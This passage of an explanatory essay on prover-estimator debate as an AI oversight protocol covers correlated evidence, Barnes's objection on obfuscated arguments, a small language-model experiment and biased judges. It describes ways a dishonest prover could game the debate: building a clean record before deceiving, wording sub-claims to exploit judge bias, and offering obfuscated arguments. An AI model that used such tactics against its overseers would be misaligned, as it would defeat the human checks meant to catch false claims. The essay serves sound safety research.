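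Weak correlation also limits how much more evidence can help. If the correlation between any two pieces is 0.01, adding pieces can't reduce the variance of the vote below that of 100 independent pieces. The post also gives an upper bound on how often the majority can be wrong. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.01, the bound is about 0.6%, however many pieces there are. The worst case requires only half the pieces to fail together.

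The post's author says that no specialist in debate has checked the argument, and doesn't claim that the theorem is wrong, since the theorem assumes independence. But the example matters for the safety guarantee. Once developers replace a claim with a vote among pieces of evidence, the vote may give a different answer from the original claim. They then have to trust that the evidence is independent to know that the debate is about the right question, so safety depends on an assumption that was needed only for usefulness before.

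The author suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and refusing to rely on a vote if the bound on it is too high. But a patient prover could build up a clean record first. Another option is to debate whether the evidence is independent, but that debate would need evidence too. UK AISI adds that biases in human judgement are highly correlated between judges and over time.

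### Barnes's objection

Barnes admired the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the original title a little misleading. Irving replied that he agreed. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked Barnes to explain. He thought many people might not have realised that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, and that the result should change their minds if so. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. Developers can stop them from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she had published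 in 2020.

Her reply is consistent with the arithmetic of the true proof. Prover-estimator debate removes the reward for the interval argument, as does the flat rule against authors. The debate improves on that rule only where an honest author can offer something more robust than a long chain of steps.

Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest side in her physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a protocol might test whether the debaters would know which part of an argument contained a flaw if it had one. Mathematicians can use general concepts to judge quickly whether a step in a proof about primality tests is plausible, but nobody has such concepts for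 the intervals.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who can't see it, would have to decide whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that takes a different route, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence about a proof's naturalness would look like. Irving thought most experiments since the original debate proposal had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

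### A first test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in both roles and describe their work as the first complete test of the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alice defended an answer and split it into smaller claims, and Bob gave probabilities. Larger models replaced the person in the last round, using a majority vote over several checks.

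Alice and Bob started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. The researchers trained them for up to 100 rounds, updating Bob every round and Alice every fifth round. Neither learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, and his probabilities did not become reliably better calibrated. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train.

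In a published debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's smaller claims drifted away from the one she was supposed to support. Bob gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what models learn from this kind of training, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Alice barely changed during training, so the experiment can't show what the rewards would teach her, and Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes of the failure. They also trained Bob to match the larger models' answers, whereas the protocol rewards him for Alice's losses. None of the debates tested obfuscated arguments. The results do show that small models struggle to split claims and estimate probabilities,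 two skills the theory assumes they have. Guan and Hou recommend training Bob on claims with certain answers before he faces an Alice who is also learning.

### When the person can only guess

The theorems assume that the person in the last round can answer, but at an uncheckable leaf the person may only have a guess. If the person says "true" with probability *j* and Bob's probability is *p*, Alice's average reward for the round is *j* − *p* when she says 1 and *p* − *j* when she says −1. As with scores based on the judge's belief, Bob does best by predicting the person's guess. The guarantee still holds in a sense, but an answer now counts as correct if it follows from the person's guesses.

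This is worse than an ordinary guess by the judge, because the last round has the largest weight and Alice decides which claim reaches it. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner imagined people who always find cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. Alice could word her smaller claims so that people's answers to them contradict their answers about the whole. Bob then has to disagree with either those people or himself, and Alice is rewarded either way.

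Irving answered that debate only speeds up a much longer process, in which people would judge every branch of the argument, so if systematic bias makes that process unsafe, debate will reproduce its errors. He hoped that other protocols could tolerate some kinds of bias. UK AISI also warns that the current theorems guarantee nothing on questions without a perfect answer. It would like a weaker theorem showing that Alice at least gives her best guess.

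### The interval argument and the true proof

If Alice halves her argument seven times in both debates under the revised proof's weights, the last round has weight 1 and the opening reward is 1/256.

In the interval argument, Bob gives "N is prime" a 0% probability, so Alice gets no opening reward. He gives each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no divisor. His probability for the part Alice picks rises to 75% after the second split, 87.5% after the third and 127/128 after the seventh. These probabilities are consistent with one another, and Alice doesn't know where the divisor is. If somebody can settle the last claim, her average reward is 0.

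With the same help, she earns at least 1/256 for the true proof. If Bob gives each step a 99% probability, the opening reward averages only 0.001, but she gains another 0.01 when the person confirms a step.

In the debates as set up, nobody can settle the last claim. The table shows Alice's average reward if both debaters play as well as they can:

| What the person does in the last round | Interval argument | True proof |
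|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 0 | 1/256 |
| Says "true" every time | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Gives a probability of 127/128, which the formula uses | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Bob's best reply to the false argument is to agree that N is prime. If he keeps his correct probabilities, Alice says that the last one is too low and gains 1/128, which is twice what he would lose by agreeing. In the third row, Bob can give the same probabilities in both debates, and Alice earns nothing for a correct proof.

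The original theorem gives no guarantee for the true proof even in the first row, because two joined claims already exceed the theorem's limit. Under the revised theorem, the true proof leads the interval argument by about 0.004, compared with about 0.016 when an outside source checked one randomly chosen claim.

Alice could do better by proving her theorem in three unrelated ways and accepting it if at least two of the proofs succeed. But few theorems have three separate proofs, and someone would have to check that the proofs don't all depend on the same lemma.
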